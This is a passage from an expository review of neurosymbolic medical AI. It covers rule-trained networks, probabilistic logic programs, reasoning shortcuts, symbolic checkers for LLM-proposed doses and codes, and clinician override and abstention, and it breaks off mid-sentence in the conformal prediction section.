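This design makes everything after the transcript interpretable and controllable, because anyone can read the formulas and edit the word lists. Its grounding depends on the transcript. If the software misses a mumbled word, the count falls as it would if the patient had forgotten it. Because the models were pretrained, the researchers needed no labels to train them, but they had to write the programs, compile the lists and compare the results with manual annotations. It is not known how much the design reduces diagnostic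 accuracy, if at all.

Rules can also make up for a shortage of labelled data. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe SimpleMind, software that uses a knowledge base of chest anatomy to determine where on an X-ray a network should search for a breathing tube. Its developers had few labelled images, but physicians agreed with the resulting alerts.

### Using rules to train a network

A logic tensor network uses rules during training and gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Ordinary logic allows only true or false, so it can't register gradual improvement. One formula for the truth of "a implies b" is min(1, 1 − a + b). Suppose a network gives a truth value of 0.9 to "this patient has kidney failure" and 0.3 to "this patient should not take metformin". The rule "kidney failure implies no metformin" is satisfied to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the training loss is 1 − 0.4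 = 0.6. Training adjusts the network to reduce that loss, ideally by raising the 0.3.

Lowering the 0.9 would reduce the loss just as well, and a network that never recognised kidney failure would always satisfy the rule. Developers also add the rule loss to the ordinary prediction loss, so the trained network may break a rule if doing so fits the labels better. The loss covers only the training patients, so nothing in the method stops the trained network from recommending metformin to a new patient with kidney failure. A hospital that needs a guarantee that the rule is followed has to check the output separately.

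*A Logic Tensor Network-Based Neurosymbolic Framework for Explainable Diabetes Prediction* (Mondal, Ferraro and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which records eight measurements for each of 768 women, including glucose, body mass index and age, and whether each woman had diabetes. The researchers wrote 15 rules. The thresholds for terms such as "high glucose" started at values from medical guidelines, and training could adjust them. The loss gave equal weight to prediction errors and unsatisfied rules.

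The rules raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92 and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.79 to 0.80. These gains are small, but the rules did not reduce accuracy on this dataset.

Some of the rules, such as "overweight implies diabetic" and "young implies not diabetic", are not literally true. If a woman is clearly both young and overweight and the network gives her a diabetes score of d, the first rule is satisfied to degree d and the second to degree 1 − d, so no score can fully satisfy both. Mondal and colleagues intend such rules as hints about risk, which makes sense in training but means that perfect satisfaction is not a sensible goal. They report a satisfaction score of 0.72, up from 0.65 without the rules. This score combines agreement with the rules and with the labels, so it does not mean that 72% of predictions obeyed the rules.

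With each prediction, the system shows how well the patient's case satisfies the rules. This tells the reader whether the diabetes score agrees with the rules, but not how the score was produced, because an ordinary neural network calculates it from the measurements. The starting thresholds come from guidelines, which gives the system some grounding, but training can move them away from the guideline values. Control is weak because changing a rule requires retraining the network, and retraining doesn't guarantee that its predictions will satisfy the new rule. The method still needs a diagnosis for every training patient.

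### Logical neural networks

In a logical neural network, the rule itself calculates the answer. People write its structure, and training fits the thresholds and the weight of each condition. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used the same diabetes dataset. Their formula for "x and y" is

max(0, min(1, β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y))).

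When β and both weights are 1, two conditions with truth values of 0.9 and 0.6 give 1 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5. If training raises w₂ to 2, the result falls to 0.1, because the second condition's shortfall from 1 counts double. Constraints on the weights keep the formula close to an ordinary "and".

One of their best rule sets predicts diabetes if a woman has a family history and is above a certain age, or if six other measurements are all high. It was right for 124 of the 154 women in the test set (80.52%) and found 33 of the 55 who had diabetes. The best conventional method, a random forest (a large set of decision trees), had an accuracy of 76.95%. No whole number out of 154 gives that percentage, so Lu and colleagues seem to have tested the conventional methods differently, perhaps by averaging over several splits of the data. A lead of that size is also only five or six women out of 154.

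Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. The network that Mondal and colleagues trained without medical rules had an AUROC of 0.90, much higher than the 0.846 of Lu and colleagues' best rule set. Data preparation and testing may therefore matter more than the choice of logic. The dataset contains impossible values, such as a blood pressure of zero, and Mondal and colleagues replaced these with the median. They note that published results on this dataset vary widely for such reasons, with accuracies as high as 98%.

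Performance depends heavily on how people write the rules. One rule required all of a family history, high insulin and a minimum age, and it found only two of the 55 women with diabetes. Training could adjust the rule's thresholds but could not change an "and" to an "or".

The learned thresholds are readable but easy to misinterpret. Lu and colleagues found that the glucose thresholds were often below 117, the median in the dataset, while the guideline threshold for diabetes in the same two-hour test is 200. They explain that a low threshold compensates for a rule that requires many conditions at once. A doctor who raised it to 200 to match the guideline would probably make the model miss more cases. This design is highly interpretable and a clinician can edit it directly, but the effect of an edit is hard to predict without testing it on patients.

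### Probabilistic logic programs

A probabilistic logic program attaches probabilities to facts and rules. *Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information* (Weitkämper, Avila and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-line example. The probability of a stroke is 0.05, and a stroke causes weakness with probability 0.2, so the probability of weakness due to a stroke is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. In an extension called DeepProbLog, neural networks can supply some of the probabilities, such as the chance that a photograph shows a drooping face.

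The researchers used DeepProbLog for a stroke detector that takes its probabilities from published statistics instead of patient records. Their source was a Dutch study of 900 people with a first stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage whose symptoms pass), along with a survey of 3,854 other people. Their simplest program puts the chance of speech problems at 49% in patients and 0.5% in everyone else, and the chance of having a stroke or attack at 0.2%. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability of a stroke or attack in someone with speech problems:

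(0.002 × 0.49) / (0.002 × 0.49 + 0.998 × 0.005) ≈ 0.16.

Anyone can trace these numbers to their source and question them. The 0.5% is partly a guess, because the survey combined facial and speech problems in one question, 1% of people said yes, and the researchers assigned half of that to each problem. The 0.2% describes the general population and is probably too low for people who seek help because of sudden symptoms.

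DeepProbLog accepts a network's output only as a starting fact, so the rules had to run from symptoms to stroke. The researchers therefore calculated a separate rule for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of five symptoms, and each additional symptom doubles the number of rules. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) describes the same restriction as an obstacle to reading symptoms from clinical notes, because symptoms in a medical model usually have causes.

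Weitkämper and colleagues also used software to compress the rules into a set of six. The short version agreed closely with the full one, scoring 0.960 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. But for a person with a drooping face and a weak limb, the full program gives an 8.9% chance of a stroke or attack, while the short version gives zero because none of its six rules covers that pair of symptoms. The face and arms are among the things public stroke campaigns teach people to check.

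These tests compared programs with each other, not with patients' diagnoses. The face network was right on 99.87% of its test photographs, but the collection contained flipped and rotated images, so some test photographs may have been altered copies of training photographs.

In *Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer's Disease A/T/N Framework*, DeLong, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested a probabilistic program on patient data. The A/T/N framework classifies people by three signs: deposits of the protein amyloid (A), abnormal tau protein (T) and neurodegeneration, the loss of nerve tissue (N). Each sign is positive or negative, which gives eight profiles. The program has two rules for each profile, one concluding that the person has Alzheimer's and one that they are healthy. It learns the probabilities of these 16 rules during training.

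A neural network estimates N from a brain scan. In model A, the values for A and T are each the share of a person's available tests that were positive. In model B, two small extra networks learn their own cut-offs. The researchers trained both models to tell people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, then applied them to 2,074 records from 533 people with MCI to predict who would develop Alzheimer's within four years.

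| Method | Future cases found (sensitivity) | Others correctly cleared (specificity) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Rules without a network | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The three rule-based methods found more future cases but raised more false alarms. This could suit a screening test, although a random forest with a lower alarm threshold might achieve similar results. The method that used rules without a network relied on measured signs of neurodegeneration and did about as well as model A, so the network could replace those measurements but did not improve on them.

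The learned rules are short enough to check by eye, and some are surprising. This table shows the probability of Alzheimer's that each model assigned to four of the profiles.

| Profile | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid only | 0.06 | >0.99 |
| Tau and neurodegeneration, no amyloid | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Amyloid and tau, no neurodegeneration | >0.99 | 0.96 |
| All three signs | 0.44 | 0.43 |

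The models' outputs are almost opposite for the first two profiles. DeLong and colleagues suggest that the standard cut-offs for amyloid and tau, which only model A uses, may not suit these data. Unsuitable cut-offs would not explain the last row. The framework defines amyloid plus tau as Alzheimer's, so adding neurodegeneration should not make the diagnosis less likely.

A program of this kind is interpretable and, when its rules come from published research, well grounded. An expert can also change a probability without retraining the network. These advantages depend on each symbol meaning what its name suggests. In DeLong and colleagues' models, the network that estimates N learned from the final diagnosis, without labels marking which scans showed neurodegeneration. Its output may therefore reflect something other than neurodegeneration, which is one possible reason for the odd result.

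### Reasoning shortcuts

A model takes a reasoning shortcut when it satisfies its rules and predicts the right labels, but its concepts have the wrong meaning. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. A model can learn when to stop while confusing pedestrians with red lights, because both are reasons to stop.

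The same could happen in medicine. Suppose a rule forbids metformin for patients with kidney failure or liver failure, and the training labels show only whether each patient could take the drug. A network that mistook every kidney failure for liver failure, and vice versa, would still get every label right. The mistake would show only when another rule used one of the conditions alone, such as one that reduces the dose of an antibiotic that the kidneys clear.

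More data sometimes helps. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses the task of adding two handwritten digits. If the only training example is a 3 and a 2 with the label 5, a network could read them as a 4 and a 1. A second example of two 3s with the label 6 would rule that out. But no amount of patient data would reveal the swap of kidney and liver failure, because the rule treats the two conditions identically. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) warns that shortcuts can persist even when the rules are correct and complete and the data are error-free and contain every possible combination.

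Changing the type of logic does not prevent shortcuts either. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows that DeepProbLog, systems with softened logic, and networks trained with a rule-based loss can all reach the lowest possible loss with the wrong concepts.

Many systems treat the probabilities of different conditions as independent, which makes shortcuts harder to notice. Suppose the evidence shows that either the kidneys or the liver have failed, but not which. Each condition should have a probability of 0.5, with no chance that both organs are healthy. A system that assumes independence instead calculates a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that neither has failed. Training can remove this error by making the network certain about one organ, which may be the wrong one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites research showing that this assumption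 prevents models from representing such uncertainty correctly. The paper itself examines how to determine whether a set of rules allows shortcuts, which developers could do before training.

How the network connects to the rules also matters. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) reduce reasoning shortcuts partly by encoding rules and constraints in a single matrix.

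The most direct safeguard is to label some of the concepts, though this requires the same kind of labelling work as concept bottlenecks. Weitkämper and colleagues did this by training their face network on labelled photographs. The diabetes models need this safeguard less because their rules use measured glucose and age directly. About half of the records for the Alzheimer's models include a measurement of cortical thickness, so researchers could compare the network's estimate of neurodegeneration with that measurement.

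### How strong the evidence is

Research on these methods has concentrated on interpretability. Acharya's *Neurosymbolic AI and Trustworthiness* summarises a systematic review by Michel-Deletie and Sarker of 54 papers from major AI conferences between 2021 and May 2023, covering medicine and other fields. Almost all aimed to make systems interpretable. Only one focused mainly on fairness and one on safety, and privacy hardly featured.

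Even the evidence on interpretability is weak, because researchers often judged their own models. Both diabetes studies, for example, describe their models as interpretable without reporting whether doctors could use the rules to spot a wrong prediction.

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues collect a wider range of medical examples, which they present as successes. In one, a system that predicts the results of stop-smoking programmes performed about as well as opaque models and also provided rules. That is a reasonable argument for the approach, but a selection of successes cannot show how often it fails. They also acknowledge that most current systems are custom-built and hard to transfer between hospitals. They call for standard benchmarks for medical neurosymbolic systems, which would let developers compare designs using the same patients and data preparation.

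## Checking a model's output against medical rules

A network trained with medical rules can still break them, so another approach is to check its output against the rules. An LLM proposes a dose, a billing code or a diagnosis, and a conventional program compares the proposal with explicit medical knowledge. The program accepts the proposal, rejects it or flags it for a clinician. Rejection suits firm limits such as a maximum dose, but a diagnosis that doesn't fit the textbook is better flagged, because the patient may simply be unusual.

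MYCIN's rules produced its advice, so they had to cover everything the program might recommend. A program that checks an LLM's output needs rules only for the errors its developers want to catch. The developers can also replace the LLM without rewriting the rules.

### A dosing rule for apixaban

Apixaban prevents blood clots. Doctors prescribe it to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, to lower their risk of stroke. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. Too much can cause serious bleeding, and too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke. Under the US FDA label, the dose falls to 2.5 mg twice a day if at least two of three conditions hold: the patient is 80 or over, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

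A checker only has to count:

n = [age ≥ 80] + [weight ≤ 60] + [creatinine ≥ 1.5]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The dose is 2.5 mg if n is 2 or 3, and 5 mg otherwise. Suppose an LLM proposes 5 mg for an 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1. Then n = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the checker stops the proposal and can display the two conditions that were met, which a doctor can compare with the label in seconds.

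Before the program can count, something has to extract the numbers from the patient's record. Every row of this table describes the same patient, so the checker should stop the 5 mg dose every time.

| What the software extracts | Conditions met | Response to a 5 mg dose |
|---|---|---|
| Age 82, weight 58 kg, creatinine 1.1 | 2 | Stops it |
| Weight 85 kg, with the digits swapped | 1 | Passes it |
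| No weight | 1 or 2 | Should flag it |
| No creatinine | 2 or 3 | Stops it |
| A leg clot as the reason for treatment | The rule does not apply | Passes it after the first week |

The 85 kg value is a concept-mapping error, and it lets through the dose that the rule is meant to prevent. The missing weight is dangerous if the programmer has treated a blank as "condition not met", because the count then stops at 1 and the dose passes. In the last row, the software has the wrong reason for the prescription. For treating clots, the label gives a different schedule of 10 mg twice a day for a week, then 5 mg twice a day.

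The checker guarantees that every dose it releases obeys the rule for the values that the software extracted. The dose is right for the patient only if those values are true and the rule is current and applies to that patient. The guarantee also covers nothing outside the rule, so a checker with only this rule would accept 2.5 mg of apixaban for the 82-year-old even if she was bleeding heavily and should not take the drug at all.

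A wrong proposal and a failed check may also have the same cause. Suppose an LLM wrongly proposes 5 mg for 100 patients, and the extraction step misreads the weight of 2% of patients. If these errors are unrelated, the checker misses about two of the 100 wrong proposals. If the LLM proposed 5 mg because it had misread the weights, and the checker uses the same misread values, it misses all 100. Taking the weight from a structured field in the record, rather than an LLM's reading of the notes, makes such a shared error less likely. Displaying the extracted values beside the verdict also helps, since a doctor looking at a frail patient may notice that "85 kg" is wrong.

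### Valid codes that are still wrong

Yu (2026), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, applies the design to ICD-10 codes, which hospitals use to record diagnoses for billing and statistics. A small medical LLM proposes codes for a patient's notes, and the software adds others from its own knowledge base. Each code must then pass five checks:

- The code exists in the official codebook.
- Something in the notes supports it.
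- The notes do not negate it.
- The condition is current.
- The code does not conflict with another under ICD-10's exclusion rules.

The existence check looks up each code in a list, so a code invented by the LLM cannot get through. A real code can still be wrong for the patient. For example, the code for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, does not belong on the record of someone whose notes say "no evidence of pulmonary embolism". Catching that error depends on the negation check, which looks for typical phrases and is not guaranteed to work. Yu also claims to guarantee that every code has supporting text, but the proof shows only that the software judged the text to be supportive.

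The check for current conditions shows how hard such judgements are. In one of Yu's constructed examples, "history of atrial fibrillation" means a past condition, so the model should output no code. In another, a woman with a "history of asthma" arrives with an acute attack, so the asthma is current. Doctors often write "history of" about a condition the patient still has, including atrial fibrillation in people who take apixaban for it.

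Yu tested the system on 5,000 cases from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as the one used for NEURON. None of the system's codes were invalid, 12% were valid but wrong, and it found 82% of the correct codes. By comparison, 6% and 8% of the codes from two smaller neural networks were invalid, as were 9% of those from GPT-4 at its most predictable setting. Some of the system's apparent errors may come from the answer key, because Yu had to convert the hospital's older ICD-9 codes, mostly by approximate matches. In the 1,215 cases with exact conversions, the share of wrong codes fell to 7%.

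A correctly programmed lookup does exclude invented codes, but these figures are poor evidence of how the whole system performs, because several of them conflict. The abstract gives the share of correct codes as 92%, while the results give 88%. For GPT-4, the results list 92% of codes as correct and 9% as non-existent, which adds up to more than 100%. When Yu switched off only the negation check, the rate of invalid codes rose from zero to 8%, although the existence check should still have removed every one.

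The knowledge base can also contain errors. Yu used software to expand it from 1,000 to 1,500 codes and then audited 200 of the new entries. Of these, 82% were fully correct, 11% were in the right category but had the wrong level of detail, and 7% were wrong. A checker that relies on a wrong entry could approve a wrong code and display the entry as justification.

### Checking sentences against a knowledge graph

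Software can look up a code directly, but it has to translate a sentence into logic before checking it. *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims* (Farrugia and Dingli, 2026) describes a program that translates statements about drugs this way, compares them with a knowledge graph, and labels each one verified, falsified or indeterminate.

Each fact in the graph has a trust weight between 0 and 1. By default, the weight is the average of five scores, which cover whether the fact has a valid digital signature, its source's reputation, its age, how complete its documentation is and how well it agrees with other sources. The program verifies a claim if the best supporting fact has a weight above 0.5 and exceeds the best opposing fact by more than 0.3. For the claim that anti-inflammatory painkillers are safe in chronic kidney disease, the support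 came from an unsigned health blog and had a weight of 0.24, while the opposition came from the European Medicines Agency and had a weight of 0.74, so the program marked the claim as falsified. A signature shows who published a fact and that nobody has altered it since, but the publisher may still be mistaken.

The program verified 30 of 50 claims, falsified one and left 19 indeterminate. The indeterminate claims included all 12 that depended on a condition, such as that patients with kidney failure should not receive drugs that harm the kidneys. The graph held only 98 facts, none of them about groups of patients. An indeterminate verdict is better than a guess, but dosing rules like the one for apixaban are also conditional, so a useful checker would have to handle them.

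Farrugia and Dingli supplied the correct logical translations for this run, so translation errors did not affect its results. They tested translation separately with a small LLM. Every translation was grammatically valid logic, but not all were accurate. On a scale where 1 means equivalent to the correct formula, the translations averaged 0.80 across all 50 claims and 0.48 across the six about drug interactions. They had no expert verdicts to compare with, so nobody knows how many of the program's 30 verifications were right.

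### How NSIDDx scores a diagnosis

A diagnosis rarely follows from a strict rule, so a checker may have to score how well the diagnosis fits the patient. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes a system that does this for clinics without specialists or reliable internet. The system runs a small LLM on an ordinary computer and took a median of 88 seconds per case.

The LLM first summarises the patient's history and lists the symptoms that are present and those the patient denies. A program matches each one to a term in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of symptoms and signs. It looks for the same words first and then for a term with a similar meaning. Each symptom gets +1 if it is present, −1 if the patient denies it and 0 if the record doesn't mention it. The LLM also proposes possible diagnoses, and the program scores each against the symptoms that medical databases list for that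 disease.

Suppose a patient has symptoms A, B and C and denies D, and the disease's profile lists A, B, D and E. The program multiplies the patient's value for each symptom by the profile's value to get what Singh calls the matrix score.

| Symptom | Patient | Disease profile | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| E | 0 | +1 | 0 |

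The products add up to 1, and dividing by the four symptoms in the profile gives 0.25. The hybrid score uses only the symptoms that are present. It averages the share of the patient's symptoms that the disease explains (two of three) and the overlap between the two lists (two of the five symptoms that appear in either):

0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.53

If the record had not mentioned D, the matrix score would be 2/4 = 0.50 and the hybrid score would still be 0.53, because only the matrix score accounts for symptoms the patient denies. But it weights every symptom in the profile equally, so denying a symptom that few patients with the disease have lowers the score as much as denying one that nearly all of them have.

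The matrix score also favours diseases with short profiles. In one of Singh's examples, a disease that explained only one of the patient's 14 symptoms scored a perfect 1.000, while another that explained 12 scored 0.625. The hybrid score reverses their order, giving the first 0.071 and the second 0.762. NSIDDx therefore searches its whole database with the hybrid score, which ignores denied symptoms.

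Each diagnosis comes with an audit string, a line of logic that lists findings in its favour. In Singh's worked case, the string translates to "breathlessness, enlarged lymph nodes in the chest, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged spleen together imply sarcoidosis". Sarcoidosis is a disease in which small clusters of immune cells, called granulomas, form in the organs. The string is easy to read but is not a sound medical rule, because lymphoma can cause all four findings. It also leaves out the patient's biopsy, which had found granulomas and was much stronger evidence. The LLM can also write these strings, but then nothing ensures that they match the calculation behind the score.

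A clinician who disagrees can add or remove symptoms and diagnoses with short commands, and the program recalculates the scores and rewrites the strings. NSIDDx flags conflicts but does not remove the LLM's low-scoring suggestions, so the decision stays with the clinician.

### The test on 750 cases

Singh tested the system on published reports of unusual cases. The table shows how often each method's suggestions included the correct diagnosis in a random sample of 500 cases, under three definitions of a match. The HPO and PrimeKG scorers each search a different medical database without using the LLM.

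| Method | Same name | Shared key word | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, top five | 6.6% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| HPO scorer, top five | 0.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| PrimeKG scorer, top five | 0.0% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Search for similar rare diseases | 2.6% | 9.4% | 23.6% |

The LLM's true accuracy probably lies between 6.6% and 75.2%. The lower figure comes from requiring the same disease name, which rejects "heart attack" when the report has "myocardial infarction". The higher figure comes from comparing meanings with an embedding model, which may accept a related but different disease. In 208 of the 500 cases, the LLM's answer matched the report only in meaning, with no key word in common, and an expert would have to read those cases to decide whether the answers were correct.

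The scorers performed poorly. Even in the other 250 cases, where every diagnosis was named in the databases, both scorers found only 8% of diagnoses when matched by meaning. Singh blames the databases for listing too few symptoms per disease, rather than the formulas, but did not test other formulas.

Mapping errors also corrupted the scores. Singh found 26 cases in which the software turned a denied symptom into a positive finding. It matched "denied: pain" to pain insensitivity, a sign of rare nerve disorders, and "no remarkable family history" to hereditary fructose intolerance. Both terms resemble the original wording but have the wrong meaning. The LLM's suggestions seem to have depended little on this step. In ten of the 12 cases where the software extracted no symptoms, the LLM still listed a diagnosis of similar meaning, presumably because it had the case text.

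### What a readable but weak checker is worth

Singh argues that a system whose reasoning a doctor can inspect and change may be more useful than a more accurate one whose failures are invisible. In Singh's view, a doctor gains little from a system that is right 80% of the time without a way to tell which 20% to distrust. This is a fair standard, and to meet it, the checker must flag answers more often when the LLM is wrong than when it is right.

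Suppose an LLM lists possible diagnoses for each of 100 cases, and 75 of the lists include the right one. A weak checker confirms four of the 75 good lists and one of the 25 bad ones. It objects to the other 71 good lists and 24 bad ones. When a doctor sees an objection, the chance that the list is good is 71/95, or about 75%, the same as before the check. Reading the checker's reasons would not change that chance, even if they were clear.

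Singh reports how well the scorers find diagnoses, which is harder than checking one, but not how often their objections coincided with the LLM's mistakes. Singh classified 96.8% of the random sample as needing some intervention from a clinician, and the symbolic scorers gave no support in 70% of cases. A warning that appears in nearly every case cannot help a doctor pick out the cases that need attention.

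The sarcoidosis case is better evidence for the design. The LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first for the patient, a 64-year-old woman, but the matrix score for sarcoidosis was −0.024, the lowest of the candidates. The score was low because the LLM had recorded seven symptoms as denied, six of which the case report had not mentioned. After a researcher deleted those six and added an enlarged spleen, which a scan had implied, the score rose to 0.098 and sarcoidosis moved to first place.

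The low score therefore exposed a real error in the symptom list, but it did not improve the diagnosis, which the LLM had already got right. The researcher was working from a published case, but a doctor who favours a wrong diagnosis could use the same commands to edit the symptoms until that diagnosis scores well. The figures also don't quite fit the formulas. The hybrid score ignores denials, yet it fell from 0.512 to 0.284 at the step where the researcher removed them. The corrected list also includes an extra symptom, skin nodules, but this would lower the hybrid score by only about 0.05 with the profile of 41 symptoms that the final scores imply.

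The most useful part of NSIDDx may be its plain list of symptoms. A doctor with the patient in the room can check a dozen entries in a minute and would notice a symptom marked as denied that the patient never denied. No user study has tested whether doctors do this or whether it improves their diagnoses.

### Controlling what the model can enter

A checker can reach a wrong conclusion if it receives wrong facts. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits which facts an LLM can enter, a restriction called controlled writes. For the apixaban rule, the LLM could enter the patient's age, weight and creatinine, but only the rule could conclude that 5 mg is the right dose. Without this limit, an LLM could enter its own answer as a fact, and the program would confirm it. In a test on legal questions, the researchers added the desired conclusion to the facts of 120 questions,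 and the restriction blocked it every time. It would not block an incorrect weight of 85 kg, because weight is a permitted kind of fact.

CPUNeSy extracts the facts more than once to catch false ones of a permitted kind, and withholds the answer if the results disagree. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,100 questions that required a medical calculation from a patient's notes. Two LLMs, Seed 2.0 Lite and a DeepSeek model, extracted the values, and one of 55 verified calculators did the arithmetic. The system either used a single result (one vote) or answered only if two results agreed (two votes).

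| Model | Votes | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | One | 866 | 103 | 131 |
| Seed | Two | 797 | 61 | 242 |
| DeepSeek | One | 824 | 88 | 188 |
| DeepSeek | Two | 698 | 35 | 367 |

The second vote removed 42 of Seed's wrong answers but also 69 correct ones. For DeepSeek, it removed 53 wrong answers and 126 correct ones. All 55 calculators gave the right answer whenever they received the right inputs, so every remaining error came from extraction, in cases where both votes had agreed on a wrong input.

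When the researchers let the same LLM answer the withheld questions from the notes and the formula, without any check, Seed got 48 of 242 wrong (about 20%) and DeepSeek got 71 of 367 wrong (about 19%). The error rates for the checked answers were 7% and 5%. A clinician who knew which answers had passed the check would therefore know which ones to examine more closely. Singh's results do not establish this for NSIDDx. Combining checked and unchecked answers got about 90% of all questions right with either model, compared with 76% for Seed and 86% for DeepSeek when the LLM did every calculation itself using the supplied formula. The unchecked answers carry no guarantee, so a hospital that used both kinds would need to label the unchecked ones.

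Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from running the rules as a program, while the extra controls mainly make the system more likely to withhold an answer. On multi-step legal questions, the best result for an LLM alone was 87.9%, compared with 98.8% for an LLM with a program to apply the rules. Adding controlled writes and a second vote lowered this to 97.1% because the system withheld seven answers, but all 233 it released were correct.

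Repeating an extraction can't remove errors that the LLM makes every time, a limit that Li and colleagues state as a mathematical bound. Suppose an LLM misreads 4% of notes the same way every time and makes a random error on 10% of the others. A single extraction is then wrong for 4% + 0.96 × 10% = 13.6% of notes. If two extractions must agree, the result is wrong for at most 4% + 0.96 × 10% × 10%, or about 5%. Further votes can bring the rate closer to 4% but never below it.

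Having an LLM recheck each fact against its source can catch some shared errors, though the benefit varies. On questions about contracts, this step withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that two DeepSeek votes had agreed on, along with 51 correct ones. For Seed, it withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 correct ones. Rechecking also can't catch errors in the source itself. If a nurse mistakenly typed 85 kg into the record, every extraction and comparison will match that figure, and the error will remain until someone looks at the patient or weighs her again.

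## How clinicians steer, correct and overrule a system

When a nurse reweighs the patient and corrects the recorded weight from 85 kg to 58 kg, the apixaban checker recalculates and stops the wrong dose. Correcting an input is the simplest form of control. Clinicians and hospitals can also change what the software infers from the input, the rules it applies, its alarm threshold, the cases it may handle and the final decision. Changes that affect one patient need different tests from changes that affect everyone.

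### What people can change

| What changes | Who usually changes it | How far the change spreads | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input, such as weight | Nurse or doctor | Every calculation for that patient that uses it | Rerun the case and check that only results that depend on weight have changed |
| An intermediate finding, such as "enlarged heart" | The clinician on the case | Conclusions about that patient that depend on it | Correct findings in cases with known diagnoses and compare the errors before and after |
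| A rule or local policy | A hospital committee | Every later patient the rule covers | Run both versions on past cases and read each case where they differ |
| An alert threshold | A hospital committee or the vendor | Every patient the system monitors | Count missed cases and false alarms at both settings, for each patient group |
| The permitted scope | Hospital managers or a regulator | Every request near or beyond the new limit | Submit cases just inside and just outside the limit |
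| The final decision | The responsible clinician | One patient, unless other software copies the decision | Check that the order sent is the one the clinician chose |

A correction may not reach text that was generated from the original record. If an LLM summarised the notes before the nurse corrected the weight, the summary may still contain 85 kg, and any program that reads it will use the old figure. The experiments with concept bottlenecks showed that correcting a finding can also have no effect or the wrong effect.

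Suppose a hospital drops an antibiotic from its first-line list and reruns last month's 1,000 recommendations under the new rule. The recommendation changes for 60 patients. For 55, the software now suggests the replacement drug, as the infection team intended. The other five are allergic to the replacement and get no suggestion, which the team should fix before the rule goes live. If the policy is a sentence in an LLM's prompt, answers may differ between two runs even without an edit. The team then has to measure that variation first, or it could mistake random differences for an effect of the edit.

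Moving an alert threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases another. Suppose a sepsis alert covers 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will develop sepsis. At a threshold of 30% risk, it flags 40 of the 50 and raises 160 false alarms. At 50%, it flags 30 and raises 60 false alarms. The higher threshold spares staff 100 false alarms but misses ten more patients. Staff might respond faster to the remaining alerts, but past records cannot show whether they would.

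Clinicians also care how an alert presents the choice. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviews with 11. Ten of the 11 preferred a mock alert that required them to opt in to a suggested change. The alternatives also differed in wording, so the opt-in design may not explain the whole preference.

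In the survey, 75% of respondents said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44% said they would for critically ill patients in intensive care. Darla and colleagues suggest testing a gradual approach that starts with lower-risk patients and expands later. Respondents judged hypothetical cases, so the survey cannot show whether the software is less reliable for sicker patients.

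### Abstention and deferral

Software can also withhold an answer and pass the case to a person, which researchers call abstention. Two measures describe how well this works:

- Coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases
- Selective error = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

A stricter standard for answering reduces coverage, but it reduces selective error only if the software tends to withhold answers that would have been wrong. In the CPUNeSy test, requiring two matching extractions instead of one halved DeepSeek's error rate but lowered coverage from 83% to 67%.

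Simple abstention depends only on how certain the system is, whereas deferral also depends on how well the person receiving the case is likely to do. Suppose a model reads 80% of blurred bedside X-rays correctly and the hospital's radiologists read 70%. Deferring on these images would add work and errors. On another type of image, the model might be right 90% of the time and the radiologists 97%. Deferring would make sense there, even though the model is more reliable than on the blurred images. To make this comparison, the hospital needs records of its own clinicians' accuracy, which may differ between a specialist and a junior doctor on a night shift.

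### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to decide how many possible diagnoses a system should give, so that the set includes the correct one in a chosen share of cases.

Suppose a hospital accepts a 10% chance that the set will miss the correct diagnosis. It collects 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of whom the developers used for training. For each patient, it calculates

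score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis.

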